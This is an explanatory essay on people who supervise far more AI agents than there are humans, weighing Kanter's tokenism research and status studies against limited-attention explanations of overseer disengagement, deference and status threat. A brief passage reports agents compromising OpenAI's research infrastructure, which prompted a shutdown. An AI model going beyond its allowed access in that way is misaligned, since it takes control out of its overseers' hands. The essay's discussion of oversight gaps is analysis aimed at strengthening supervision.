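# People as a small minority in teams of AI agents they supervise

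## What it means to be outnumbered by the agents one supervises

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Between human messages, a chatbot waits, while an agent repeats a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with a batch of receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, sorts the expense and submits it through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

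Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which any AI system with tools for taking actions is an agent. The stricter definition is more useful for questions about supervision, because the difficulty begins when a system keeps working while nobody is watching it.

An overseer is a person responsible for directing, checking, approving or stopping the work of AI agents. Few overseers have that title. Most are programmers, marketers or researchers who want a job done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that they must also catch the agent's mistakes while it works.

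### What overseers do, and why organisations want them

An overseer sets the goal, answers questions along the way, approves or refuses particular actions, reviews the result, and stops the work if it goes wrong. How much of each an overseer does depends on the product and the person. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve every action. Users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, so Anthropic added a mode in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before anything runs.

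In Anthropic's usage data, which run to early 2026, people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, a turn being one continuous stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced people watching for trouble instead of checking each step. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people step in at the right moments. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, most commonly to offer the user a choice between approaches.

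Organisations rely on people to oversee agents while they work because other safety measures have gaps. Mitchell and colleagues make the standard argument that an agent can take a wrong action that is hard or impossible to undo, and that a reviewer who sees only the finished output will miss some errors. Developers also cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, because agents are meant to work without anyone specifying the sequence. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret what a system produces, override it and guard against trusting it too readily. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, add that an AI system cannot take full responsibility for a decision, so a person has to take some of it.

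Sometimes people do stop the work. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they temporarily shut down a service that training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, expects 2.5 agents for every person in the near future and still wants a kill switch, as Kobie (2026) reports in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*. But a kill switch helps only if the person knows when to use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that kill switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible, and that oversight gets harder when many agents interact at a speed no person can match.

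### Counting agents and people

The agent-to-human ratio is the number of AI agents in a team or organisation divided by the number of people. Among heavy users, it now varies widely. At the low end, *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) reported around 3,000 agents and 1,300 employees at the software company ClickUp, a ratio of a little over two. At the high end, researchers on the project in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) ran about 10,000 agents at once in a single group.

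Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) brought the idea into management discussions, inverting the fraction and naming it the "human-agent ratio". Microsoft advised that too few agents per person wastes capacity, too many overwhelms human judgement, and the right balance depends on the task.

Some companies count hours instead of agents, and the two measures can't be compared directly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August 2026. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. A count of agents gives the same weight to an agent that runs once a month as to one that never stops, while a count of hours can be the same for one agent running all day as for twenty running briefly.

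The choice of measure matters when applying sociological research on rare people in groups, which treats a group as heavily lopsided at about 85 to 15, or 5.7 agents per person. ClickUp's employees make up about 30% of the combined headcount, so by that standard they are a minority but not a rare one. Anthropic's staff, measured in hours, are just past the threshold at 14%. Neither figure shows how many agents a particular employee works with, since a company with two agents per employee can include one person who runs thirty and another who runs none.

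### Number, authority and membership

Being few in number, holding formal authority, and being seen as a member of the same team are separate facts about an overseer's position. A teacher with thirty pupils is heavily outnumbered, but has authority over them and is not one of them. Few people would explain the teacher's troubles by rarity alone. A woman in a sales team of men is also outnumbered, but she belongs to the team and has no authority over the others. Overseers of AI agents resemble the teacher in some workplaces and are closer to the saleswoman in others, and much of the argument about whether the older findings apply to them depends on which comparison fits.

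Formal authority may also be a poor measure of influence. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) uses the term "Minotaur" for arrangements in which people keep a formal override but the AI system determines how things actually run. One example is a hospital where software sets the default order in which patients are seen and clinicians have limited power to change it. The clinicians are formally in charge, but on most days the software's ordering stands. Lou and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can take its assignments from people and still flatten a team's hierarchy, because expertise no longer matches positions on the organisation chart.

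Membership is the hardest of these to define. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, define a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one autonomous agent working towards a common goal. They add that researchers still dispute whether AI systems count as full teammates, and that many of the "team members" in experiments are better described as tools. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five quite different kinds of team. They complain that the usual definitions give no clear way to tell a teammate from a tool, except by whether someone perceives it as a teammate.

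Their review supplies a useful distinction from the psychology of human teams between a designated leader, who belongs to the team, and an external manager, who directs it from outside. An overseer who works as an external manager is not a minority in the team, because they are not a member of it. An overseer who argues over drafts with the agents and does some of the work is much closer to being a rare member of a mixed group.

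In Microsoft's survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, 52% said they treat AI as a tool for carrying out commands and 46% as a thought partner. A thought partner is not quite a colleague, and the survey is from early 2025, before many of these people had worked with agents. Still, the near-even split is hard to explain with any theory that assumes people experience the agents as a group they belong to. Lou and colleagues add that agents place less of a social and emotional burden on people than human teammates do. If being the only one of one's kind is hard because colleagues stare, gossip or leave someone out, a crowd of agents may not reproduce the difficulty.

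### Agents that people see and agents that they do not

Some agents have names and use the company's chat program to post updates and ask people questions. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents at Anthropic that take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings. Such an agent at least outwardly resembles a colleague, and a person can get used to it, find it irritating, or wonder what it will be given to do next.

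Other agents are subagents, which a main agent starts to split up a task and which report back to it. The user sees only a summary of their work, or nothing. Anthropic concedes that such work is "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions" and says it is still looking for ways to help users follow and steer it. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents its researchers run at once, so a researcher who starts one agent may appear in the figures as running five. In an extreme case, the agents in the Navier–Stokes project sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours, or more than eight a second, which is too fast for anyone to read.

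A high ratio of agents to people does not by itself put anyone in a social minority. A person who works with one named agent backed by fifty hidden subagents probably experiences them socially as one agent, although all fifty are still sources of error that matter for safety.

### Two explanations for the same failure

The question is whether findings about people who are a small minority in a group can predict how outnumbered overseers behave. Three responses matter most. Overseers may disengage, giving less attention or effort or identifying less with the team while keeping their formal duty. They may defer, accepting the agents' views or actions without judging them independently. Or they may feel a status threat, believing they could lose esteem, influence or rank to the agents.

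The social explanation starts from Rosabeth Moss Kanter's study of women in a corporate sales force, where the few women drew extra attention, faced extra pressure and were confined to narrow roles. Applied to teams of AI agents, it implies that people behave differently because they are among very few humans in the group.

The rival explanation does not depend on being in a group. Agents produce more than people can read, remember and check. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. That figure shows that attention is scarce, but not that people oversee badly, since they may spend some of that time thinking.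 Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and argue that long reliance on automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their account would apply even to a person supervising a single agent, though more agents make the problem worse because there is more to check.

Both explanations predict disengagement and deference, so finding either one settles little. A person who approves everything may feel outvoted or may just be tired. Status threat is more telling, because a shortage of attention gives nobody a reason to fear for their rank. The best evidence would come from changing one thing at a time:

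| Change | If rarity in the group is the cause | If limited attention is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get names and post in the shared chat, with no more work to check | The overseer behaves differently | Little changes |
| The same agents produce twice as much work to check | Little changes | Checking gets worse |
| A second person joins the team but does none of the checking | The overseer behaves differently | Little changes |

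In real workplaces, the effects of being in a small minority are usually hard to separate from the effects of limited attention. A company that adds agents usually adds colleagues, messages and work to check all at once, and an agent that posts in the chat also interrupts people. What happened in each of the following cases therefore needs to be compared with the predictions of both theories.

The cases also differ in how directly they bear on AI. Studies of saleswomen or of men in mostly female occupations are about people working with other people, so they apply to people who supervise AI agents only by analogy. Experiments and companies in which people worked with AI agents give direct evidence, but there is less of it than the amount of writing on human-AI teams suggests. By mid-2024, Schmutz and colleagues could find only two studies of the mix of people and AI systems in a team.

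## Kanter's study of women in a corporate sales force

In the 1970s the American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied a large multinational company, to which she gave the pseudonym "Indsco". According to Brewis and Pecis (2019), in *Rosabeth Moss Kanter*, she chose it partly because it claimed to be socially conscious. The company had recently begun to let women into sales. *Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) puts the sales force at 300 people, 20 of them women, or one woman for every 14 men.

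Kanter watched people at work and interviewed the saleswomen and some of their colleagues and managers. She published the results in 1977 in a book, *Men and Women of the Corporation*, and in an article, *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, which sets out the theory most compactly (Kanter, 1977).

Zimmer (1988), in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, explains how Kanter drew the theory from her fieldwork. Kanter saw how men treated the women and how the women reacted. She also saw that women in high-level positions were always a tiny share of their work group, and she concluded that this caused the behavior she had seen. She did not compare these groups with others at Indsco that had more women, or with other firms. The study is therefore much better at describing what can happen to people in a small minority than at showing that their small numbers are the cause.

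The saleswomen were also new. Izraeli (1983), in *Sex Effects or Structural Effects?*, points out that the salesmen thought a woman out of place in the job and did not know her personally. Izraeli adds that people fall back on stereotypes when they know little about an individual. Some of what Kanter saw might therefore have faded with time, even if the numbers of men and women had stayed the same. Effects seen in people who have just started working with AI agents might fade too.

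Kanter concluded that "rarity and scarcity, rather than femaleness per se" shaped the women's working lives. She expected similar effects for a lone black person among whites, a lone man among women or a few foreigners among natives. She also interviewed a blind man who felt conspicuous and under pressure to succeed among sighted colleagues. Her general claim about rarity is the only reason to use a study of a 1970s sales force to forecast the experience of people who supervise AI agents.

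### Four types of group

Kanter sorted groups by the proportions of the types of people in them. The boundaries are approximate.

| Type of group | Majority to minority | What Kanter expected |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100:0 | There is no minority |
| Skewed | 85:15 or more lopsided | The majority controls the culture and treats the few as symbols of their type |
| Tilted | Roughly 84:16 to 65:35 | Minority members can form alliances, and others start to tell them apart |
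| Balanced | Roughly 64:36 to 50:50 | Neither type controls the culture, and individual differences matter more |

Kanter called the majority in a skewed group "dominants" and the few "tokens". Here, "token" always means a person who belongs to a rare type, not a fragment of text, as it usually does in writing about AI.

Later researchers have used different cutoffs. *The influence of gender ratios on academic careers* counts a group as tilted until the minority reaches 40%, and Izraeli treated committees with up to 20% women as skewed. Kanter developed the theory from skewed groups alone, so 85:15 only suggests where the effects begin. Forecasts therefore shouldn't depend on whether one person oversees five agents or seven, even though those teams fall on either side of that ratio.

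In a team of two people and eighteen agents, the people make up 10%, so the team is skewed by any definition. Adding a third person would bring their share to 14%, and adding a fourth would bring it to 18%, making the team tilted. According to the theory, the original two should then find life easier. But if the newcomers share the checking, each person's load falls from nine agents to four and a half, so the limited-attention explanation also predicts an improvement. Both explanations depend on the same ratio, so hiring more overseers and seeing whether things improve would do little to show which one is right.

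### From rarity to pressure, isolation and narrow roles

In Kanter's theory, each of three ways people perceive tokens has its own consequence. The first perception is visibility, the extra attention a token gets for being rare. Kanter cited a 1976 experiment in which people watched a film of a group at work. They paid more attention to a lone black man in a white group than to any one of the white men, but in racially mixed groups they paid everyone about equal attention. As Zimmer notes, none of the films showed a lone white man in a black group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being rare from the effect of being black.

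Visibility leads to performance pressure, the strain of having your work noticed more and treated as evidence about everyone of your type. At Indsco, the men treated a woman's successes and failures as information about women in general. Brewis and Pecis report that even what the women wore and who they sat with at lunch came to matter. One woman told Kanter that the men were "expecting me to prove something one way or the other".

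Tokens responded in two ways. Some overachieved, trying to outperform everyone else or to turn their difference into an advantage. Others avoided notice by staying out of conflict and adopting the men's manners. Zimmer calls this second response underachievement and says that both responses hindered promotion. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic management texts, Kanter used such behaviour to reinterpret what psychologists had called women's "fear of success". On her account, a woman who avoided notice was reacting to her situation. Kanter also thought that overachieving was stressful for tokens even when the work went well.

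The next step is contrast, or "polarization" in Kanter's terms. When a token joins a group, the majority become aware of what they have in common and start to exaggerate it, which sharpens the boundary between them and the newcomer. Men at Indsco showed off their camaraderie and prowess when a few women were present. Chaudhry (2023), in *Catch-22*, lists jokes, interruptions, loyalty tests and withheld information among the ways a majority keeps a token slightly outside the group. A woman could accept being an outsider and miss the informal contact that helps a career, or try to become an insider and lose other women's support.

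The last step is assimilation, in which the majority distort a token's characteristics to fit a stereotype they already hold. It leads to role encapsulation, or confinement to a narrow role that fits others' expectations of one's type. Kanter found four such roles at Indsco. The "mother" comforted the men, the "seductress" attracted them and usually acquired a powerful protector, and the "pet" amused them and cheered them on, but no one took her competence seriously. The "iron maiden" refused the other three roles, and the men thought her able but unfeminine. People also mistook saleswomen for secretaries or wives. Izraeli describes another role, the "status specialist", whom the group expects to look after the needs of her own kind.

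These steps can reinforce one another. A woman who keeps quiet to avoid attention gives the men a reason to think that women lack ambition, and they are then more suspicious of the next woman who joins. Zimmer summarises the theory as a cycle in which the majority's behaviour limits the token's choices, and what she then does affects how the majority judge her.

### Two people among eighteen agents

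Suppose the two people in the team of twenty approve and check the work of eighteen programming agents. Everything said about them below is inferred by analogy, except where a study of AI agents is cited.

At Indsco the majority watched the minority. Here it is less clear who watches, but managers are the most likely. A manager who wonders whether people still add anything to the team has only two people to judge by. If one lets a serious bug through, the manager may conclude that human review is useless, or, if the other is slow, that people hold the team up. This is close to what Kanter described, because a human audience is judging a type from very few cases. Unlike the salesmen, who could count on being judged as individuals, the eighteen agents run on the same model and share many of their faults, so a sensible manager would judge them as a type too.

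A typical system also logs each approval and refusal, and often how long the person took. An overseer who knows the log exists may work as if somebody will read it, even if nobody ever does. The agents can also have a full view of what people do. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that could see and edit everything in a shared workspace, as a human teammate would.

If each of the eighteen agents asks for approval once every half hour, the two people together face a queue of 36 requests an hour, which gives each of them about three minutes and twenty seconds per request. They are under this pressure because they are few, but someone who thought of the agents as printers would feel it just as much. The queue is therefore evidence that limited attention explains the pressure, unless people can be shown to mind the queue more when the requests seem to come from colleagues.

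*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people dislike having an agent present. After office workers' teams added an AI agent to the group chat, one worker said that its presence undercut the candid conversation they had tried to encourage, and another suspected that the team was using the chat less. Some set up private chats without agents, for hiring decisions or just to keep a sense of autonomy. This looks much like a token trying to avoid notice. But the agent was the newcomer in a space that belonged to people, so they weren't withdrawing because they were outnumbered, and being observed by something unpredictable seems to be enough to cause the same behavior.

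Both responses to performance pressure apply fairly easily to a person overseeing AI agents. An overachieving overseer would reread every line, rerun tests that had already passed and perhaps refuse more actions than necessary, to prove that a person was worth having. An overseer who wanted to avoid attention would approve actions quickly and rarely object. In many workflows, a refusal draws more attention than an approval because it stalls the agent and somebody may ask about the decision, whereas an approval only adds a line to a log.

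Boundary heightening applies least well to teams of AI agents. Agents do not tell jokes at a person's expense to remind themselves what they have in common, but they can still leave the person out unintentionally. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe a research system at Anthropic in which agents write their findings to shared files instead of passing everything through a coordinating agent. This saves money and avoids a bottleneck, but a person who reads only the coordinator's summary will miss much of what the agents exchanged. That person lacks information, like a saleswoman whom the men left out of a conversation, but has much less reason than she does to feel rejected.

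The obvious narrow role for a person in such a team is approver. A software engineer with twenty years' experience may end up only answering yes or no. Another role is taking the blame, since somebody has to answer for a decision and there are only two people to choose from. These roles are a little like Izraeli's status specialist, because the team gives its people the jobs that only a person can hold, whatever else they are good at.

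The four roles at Indsco came from the men's stereotypes, but the approver's role comes from a company's procedures and, for some systems in the EU, from the law as well. A company can change its procedures quickly. Calling this role encapsulation in Kanter's sense would require evidence that others ignore what the person can do because of assumptions about what role people should have. A manager who sends every design question to the agents, even though the engineer knows the answer, would be a good example.

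### Forecasts and the assumptions behind them

Kanter's theory was about people, so any forecast it makes possible about AI agents needs extra assumptions. Every such forecast assumes that the overseer experiences the agents as a group to work in and not as a set of tools. Microsoft's survey suggests that this assumption may already be false for many overseers.

| Forecast | Assumptions added to the theory | Number | Evidence that limited attention would not explain |
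|---|---|---|---|
| Status threat | Overseers experience the agents as a group they work in; someone whose opinion matters compares people with agents | 2 | They worry about their standing even when there is little to check |
| Disengagement | Both of the above; overseers respond to pressure by keeping out of sight; keeping out of sight means checking less | 4 | They check less after the company adds agents, though the amount of work stays the same |
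| Deference | Both of the above; overseers respond to pressure by keeping out of sight; a refusal attracts more notice than an approval | 4 | They refuse less often when managers can see who refused |

Status threat needs the fewest assumptions, and studies of people offer it some support. Izraeli asked members of union committees in Israeli factories to rate their own influence from one to five. On committees with no more than 20% women, women rated theirs at 3.43 on average and men at 4.19. On balanced committees the figures were 3.63 and 3.82, a difference that could be due to chance. Hewstone and colleagues found that academics thought their own sex had less impact and status in settings where it made up a smaller share. People in a small minority do tend to feel less important, but the effect of proportions can be modest. On Izraeli's committees, a member's sex accounted for 12% of the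 variation in perceived influence and the type of committee for only 3%.

The prediction that overseers will disengage is less certain. At Indsco, a saleswoman could avoid notice by staying out of arguments while working as hard as ever. An overseer might likewise stay quiet in meetings and still check everything. The theory also allows for the opposite of disengagement, because some tokens overachieve. Since it fits both outnumbered overseers who slack off and those who check obsessively, observing either would be little evidence for it.

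Looking at the spread of effort would make the forecast easier to disprove. If performance pressure pushes some people to overachieve and others to hide, adding agents without adding work should produce more of both extremes, even if average effort barely changes. Limited attention gives no reason to expect this, since there is no more work to check. A company with good logs could look for the difference if it could also tell careful checking from slow checking.

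The theory also suggests that overseers might defer to the agents in order to belong, as some women at Indsco tried to become insiders by passing the men's loyalty tests. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than the one in the table, but it does assume that an overseer wants to be accepted by eighteen programming agents. Some people may feel this way about an agent they talk to every day, but the wish to belong is hard to believe as a general explanation of why overseers approve things. People may also defer because the agents are usually right, an explanation that requires no theory of groups.

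The number of assumptions matters because a forecast holds only if all of them do. If, for illustration, each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true of a given workplace, the forecast of status threat would have about a 49% chance of applying and the other two about 24% each. The real probabilities are unknown, and some assumptions are much safer than others. Still, Kanter's theory is least able to forecast disengagement and deference, the failures that matter most for safety.

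### Whether agents can be a majority

The main objection to this comparison is that software agents are not a social group. The salesmen had jobs to protect, a shared culture, and ideas about women formed long before any woman joined the sales force. Eighteen agents have no careers for a newcomer to threaten. Unless someone shows that the agents have group interests or prejudices, it is odd to model them on the salesmen, whose behavior is the subject of a large part of Kanter's theory.

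Zimmer made a related complaint about applying the theory to people, as part of a wider argument that status and power matter more than numbers. Kanter and Barry Stein had presented the theory in a book about an O among Xs. Zimmer replied that numbers easily seem decisive in a group of letters because letters have no content, whereas real categories of people come with reputations and unequal power. Kanter had acknowledged that the effects apply only to "significant types" of people and may vary with the history between them. People and AI agents are certainly different types, but the history between them is only a few years long.

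Schneier and Sanders mention experiments in which thousands of agents chatted with one another and formed echo chambers, and others in which agents playing a game together took on distinct roles. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean machines have human-like characteristics, since developers take inspiration from people when designing AI systems and train them on human feedback. An echo chamber among the agents could matter a good deal to an overseer, because eighteen agents that have converged on the same mistake look like eighteen independent opinions. But agreement among agents is different from prejudice against a person, and nothing in these experiments suggests that agents unite against one.

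Some of the effects may arise because a person feels outnumbered, even if the majority is not hostile. Izraeli's study of committees gives this some support. She asked members whether men or women were better at five skills that a union officer needs, and scored the answers from −1 (favouring women) to +1 (favouring men). Women scored 0.23 on skewed committees, where they were the minority, and −0.09 on balanced ones. Men's scores hardly differed, at 0.47 and 0.52. In one comparison by Hewstone and colleagues, women in the minority also perceived more polarisation between the sexes than the men did. King, Hebl and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding Tokenism*, surveyed 155 women in various occupations and found that tokens tended to see their workplace as inequitable.

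This evidence is suggestive, but all of these women worked with men and had dealt with men all their lives. Their perceptions may have been accurate, or may have come from earlier jobs, so they do not show that anyone would come to feel like a token among a majority that neither excludes nor judges them. Testing that would take experiments in which AI teammates outnumber people.

Another reply attributes the effects to managers rather than agents. Managers are people with stereotypes and the power to act on them, so they can make an overseer visible and confine that person to approving things, even if the agents are indifferent. This could explain performance pressure and role encapsulation, but not boundary heightening. If only the managers are watching, however, two people should feel just as exposed beside one large program that does the work of eighteen agents. The overseers' trouble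 would then come from being compared with a machine, not from the number of agents.

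## Token men and the question of status

The saleswomen at Indsco were few, but they were also newcomers with little power in a job that many colleagues considered men's work. Any of these facts might explain their difficulties. People who supervise AI agents usually resemble them only in being few. They can overrule the agents, and many did the work before the agents did. The most useful comparison is therefore with people who were rare but had high status, such as men in nursing. Kanter meant her theory to cover such people too, so they are also a hard test of it.

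### Three tests of the theory

Eve Spangler, Masha Gordon and Ronald Pipkin (1978) compared women at two law schools, one where women were 20% of the students and one where they were about a third. Zimmer, who reviewed the study, reports that women at the first school had lower grades than the men, spoke less in class and thought more about quitting. Izraeli (1984) reports in *The Attitudinal Effects of Gender Mix in Union Committees* that women at the second school were more likely than men to earn outstanding grades.

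Kanter would have predicted this result. But the comparison covers only two schools, and the one with fewer women was also the elite one, which might explain the grades. Low grades might in turn explain the thoughts of quitting. Zimmer adds that the schools did not differ significantly in how isolated women were, and that the evidence on narrow roles conflicted. Women at the elite school were more likely to avoid corporate law, a prestigious field, but women at the other school were more likely to choose specialties seen as feminine.

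Izraeli's 1983 study of Israeli union committees compared 18 skewed committees with seven balanced ones. Members rated their own influence and explained why a committee needed a woman. About two-thirds of those on the skewed committees said it was to represent women, compared with just under half on the balanced ones. All but one of the factories had already had a woman on the previous committee, so Izraeli had some reason to think that the effects of small numbers last beyond the first encounter. However, women made up an average of 38% of the workforce in the factories with skewed committees, compared with 75% in those with balanced ones, so the study can't separate the effects of the mix on the committee from those of the mix on the shop floor.

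Hewstone and colleagues measured more of Kanter's effects separately and found less evidence for them. Their first study surveyed 188 academics at a British university, some in departments averaging 92% men and the rest in departments averaging 73%. Women in the more lopsided departments did not feel more visible, less satisfied, more isolated or more stressed than women in the others. Only 12 women from the more lopsided departments took part, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

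One measure did change with the proportions. The academics marked how far apart the weakest and strongest men in their department were on qualities such as productivity, then did the same for the women. Both sexes saw the women as more alike than the men, and more so in the 92% departments, which is close to what Kanter called assimilation.

The second study, of 88 academics in Italy, included departments with roughly equal numbers of women and men. Even in those departments, both sexes agreed that men had more impact on decisions. Women rated women's impact above men's only in the one department where women were the majority, which was also the only one where most full professors were women, so either numbers or rank could explain the difference. Only three men from that department answered, too few to say much about how it feels to be an outnumbered man.

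Hewstone and colleagues call the overall support for Kanter "quite modest", which seems right for all three tests. The effects were mostly on how people saw themselves and each other. Apart from the findings on grades and speaking in class, the tests provide little evidence that being in a small minority changes how well people work, and the forecasts about overseers depend on such evidence.

### Low status, the wrong job and intrusion

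Zimmer explains the patchy results by arguing that the men at Indsco reacted to women as inferiors, and much less to how few women there were. If scarcity were the cause, hiring more women should help, but Zimmer cites a study of managers at two companies in which women in less lopsided settings reported more pressure and more opposition from men. In the car industry, sexual harassment became more frequent and more severe as women's numbers approached men's. Zimmer compares this with housing. Americans worried about a "tipping point" when black families moved into white neighbourhoods, but although the arithmetic is the same, nobody used the phrase when white families moved into black ones.

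The most relevant evidence in Zimmer's review is a 1983 study by Anthony Dworkin and colleagues of teachers in city schools, in groups that varied by race as well as sex. Teachers from lower-status groups were less committed to the job and more alienated when they were tokens among higher-status colleagues. Higher-status tokens among lower-status colleagues showed neither effect.

Janice Yoder (1991) argued, in Hewstone and colleagues' summary, that Kanter's account mixes up rarity with three other things: low status, doing a job that people consider wrong for one's sex, and intruding, or being among the first of one's kind to enter. Yoder concluded that rare women in "inappropriate" jobs tend to experience pressure, isolation and narrow roles, but that rare men in such jobs do not.

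A programmer who checks the work of coding agents meets none of Yoder's three conditions. The programmer outranks the agents, does a job that people have always done, and was there before them. If Yoder is right, the programmer should escape most of what happened to the saleswomen, however many agents the company adds.

Izraeli reached a similar view by distinguishing dominance in numbers from dominance that a society has built up over time. In one example, a mother sits on a park bench with five fathers who are also minding babies. She is a token, but she is likely to lead a conversation about infant care.

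### Men who gained from being rare

In 1992 the sociologist Christine Williams named the "glass escalator", the tendency of men in mostly female occupations to rise faster than the women around them. She interviewed 76 men in nursing, elementary teaching, librarianship and social work, and found that they reached administrative jobs in disproportionate numbers. Larger surveys give this finding some support. *Riding the glass escalator to the principal's office* (Cognard-Black) used data on 5,734 American schoolteachers and found that men in elementary schools were more likely than women to move up into administration. *Going up! Exploring the phenomenon of the glass escalator in nursing* (Brandford and Brandford-Stevenson) reports that men make up about 10% of the nursing workforce and hold close to half of the top leadership posts.

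The advantage isn't universal. *Is There a Glass Escalator for Male Nurses in Canada?* (2011) reports only a very small advantage in reaching supervisory jobs, among registered psychiatric nurses. In *Racializing the Glass Escalator*, Wingfield studied Black men in nursing and found that the advantage depends on race as well as sex. This fits the status explanation well, because Black and white men are both rare in nursing but do not have the same status.

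Izraeli's 1984 paper most directly addresses whether outnumbered men feel they have influence. It used the same survey as the 1983 study but compared 25 mostly male committees with ten mostly female ones. The minority held 20 to 40% of the seats in each committee. The influence ratings are again out of five.

| | In the majority | In the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.76 | 4.16 |
| Women | 3.84 | 3.19 |

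Women felt less influential when they were in the minority, while men in the minority felt more influential. Izraeli suggests that a mostly female committee treats its few men as natural leaders, and that the men come to see themselves that way.

Another possible explanation is that the mostly female committees gave everyone more say, since women also felt more influential on them. Izraeli tested whether the type of committee mattered more for one sex than the other and found no significant difference, but the minority included only 15 men. The results give no sign that being outnumbered made men feel weaker, and even that is a problem for a theory that expects it to weaken anyone.

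One plausible way to reconcile the two sets of findings is that rarity attracts attention, and attention helps people when observers already expect a lot of them. One male nurse whom Zimmer quotes felt that male doctors singled him out as the most competent nurse and kept him informed even about patients who weren't his. The benefit came from other men, who ranked above him. An overseer likewise reports to another person, who may well give two people the credit for what eighteen agents produce, because agents aren't candidates for promotion.

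This depends on there being higher posts to rise to. *Women in Top Leadership Positions* reports that Williams later criticised the original idea, partly because it assumed stable jobs with higher posts above them. A company that replaces a department with two overseers and many agents may have removed most of those higher posts.

Overseers also cannot count on high expectations as much as male nurses can. The men in these studies benefited from the stereotype that men make good leaders. An overseer has formal authority, but the manager may believe that the agents write better code. Few people in this research had authority without a reputation for competence, and visibility could hurt an overseer in that position as it hurt the saleswomen.

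### What happens as a group's share changes

Status also affects what happens when a minority grows. Contact theories predict that relations improve because people have more chances to get to know each other as individuals, while competition theories predict that relations get worse because a larger minority is a more serious rival for jobs and influence. Tolbert, Andrews and Simons (1995) tested both predictions in *The effects of group proportions on group dynamics*, using the changing share of women in American sociology departments.

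*The Effects of Gender Composition in Academic Departments on Faculty Turnover* (Tolbert, Simons and colleagues, 1995) provides better evidence on the size of the effect. The study followed 50 academic departments from 1977 to 1988. Women left at a higher rate as their share grew, which competition theory predicts, but their turnover began to fall once the share reached about 35 to 40%. A rising share of women either made no real difference to men's turnover or reduced it, so the study found no sign that the women joining drove out the men already there. Turnover is an indirect measure of conflict, since some women may have left because other universities were trying to hire them.

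Harvard provided a cleaner test by assigning first-year students to roommates at random. Some months later, the students chose whom to live with the following year. *Contact and Group Structure* reports that interracial pairs who shared a two-person room were no more likely to split up than white pairs. Pairs split more often when one East Asian student had lived with two white students. Whether contact went well therefore depended on the mix within a single room, even at a ratio of two to one. This is a reason for overseers to pay more attention to how many agents each person deals with directly than to the ratio for the whole company.

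### Incumbents who have become few

Nearly all of these studies concern a few newcomers joining many incumbents. With AI agents, the newcomers come to outnumber the people who used to do the work. None of the three tests of Kanter's theory followed incumbents through such a change. Research on male nurses doesn't cover it either, because the men were newcomers to an occupation that women already dominated.

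Izraeli's argument about long-standing dominance suggests that people would go on setting the rules. Programmers decided what counts as good code, and agents largely work to those standards. But the men in Izraeli's factories got their status from the wider society, and the mix of men and women on one committee could hardly change that. Programmers' status rests partly on being the ones who can program, and capable agents weaken that status wherever they work. The overseer's status may therefore be falling while the ratio of agents to people rises, which makes their effects hard to separate in any real company.

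Status threat is the earlier forecast that holds up best, though for a different reason. The overseer no longer has to feel like a token, because competition theory requires only a growing rival, and agents are one if the employer can give them more of the work. The two theories differ on when the threat should be worst. Kanter expected the effects to be strongest in very lopsided groups. Izraeli quotes the sociologist Robert Bierstedt, who held that tension is greatest when a minority is about to become the majority. In a team with two people, that happens at about two agents, so on Bierstedt's view adding an eighteenth should matter much less. A company could test which pattern fits by surveying its staff as it adds agents, although people who fear for their jobs may keep worrying long after they are outnumbered.

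The forecast of performance pressure still applies to overseers whose skill managers doubt, but those whom managers already respect may instead gain from being among the few people left, much as the male nurses did. Role encapsulation also still applies, though the role is more flattering. Izraeli attributes the men's confidence to others casting them as leaders because they were men. Similarly, a programmer whom the company treats as a natural manager of agents gains rank but may get little chance to program.

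Kanter's theory gives less reason to expect disengagement and deference from a person with secure authority, because both predictions relied on motives that make most sense for someone of low status, such as staying out of sight or wanting the majority's acceptance. Competition theory even suggests the opposite, since the majorities in these studies resisted newcomers who threatened them. A threatened overseer might therefore refuse more of the agents' actions and look harder for mistakes. If familiarity makes people more comfortable with agents, as contact theory suggests, they may also check the agents less, which would weaken oversight.

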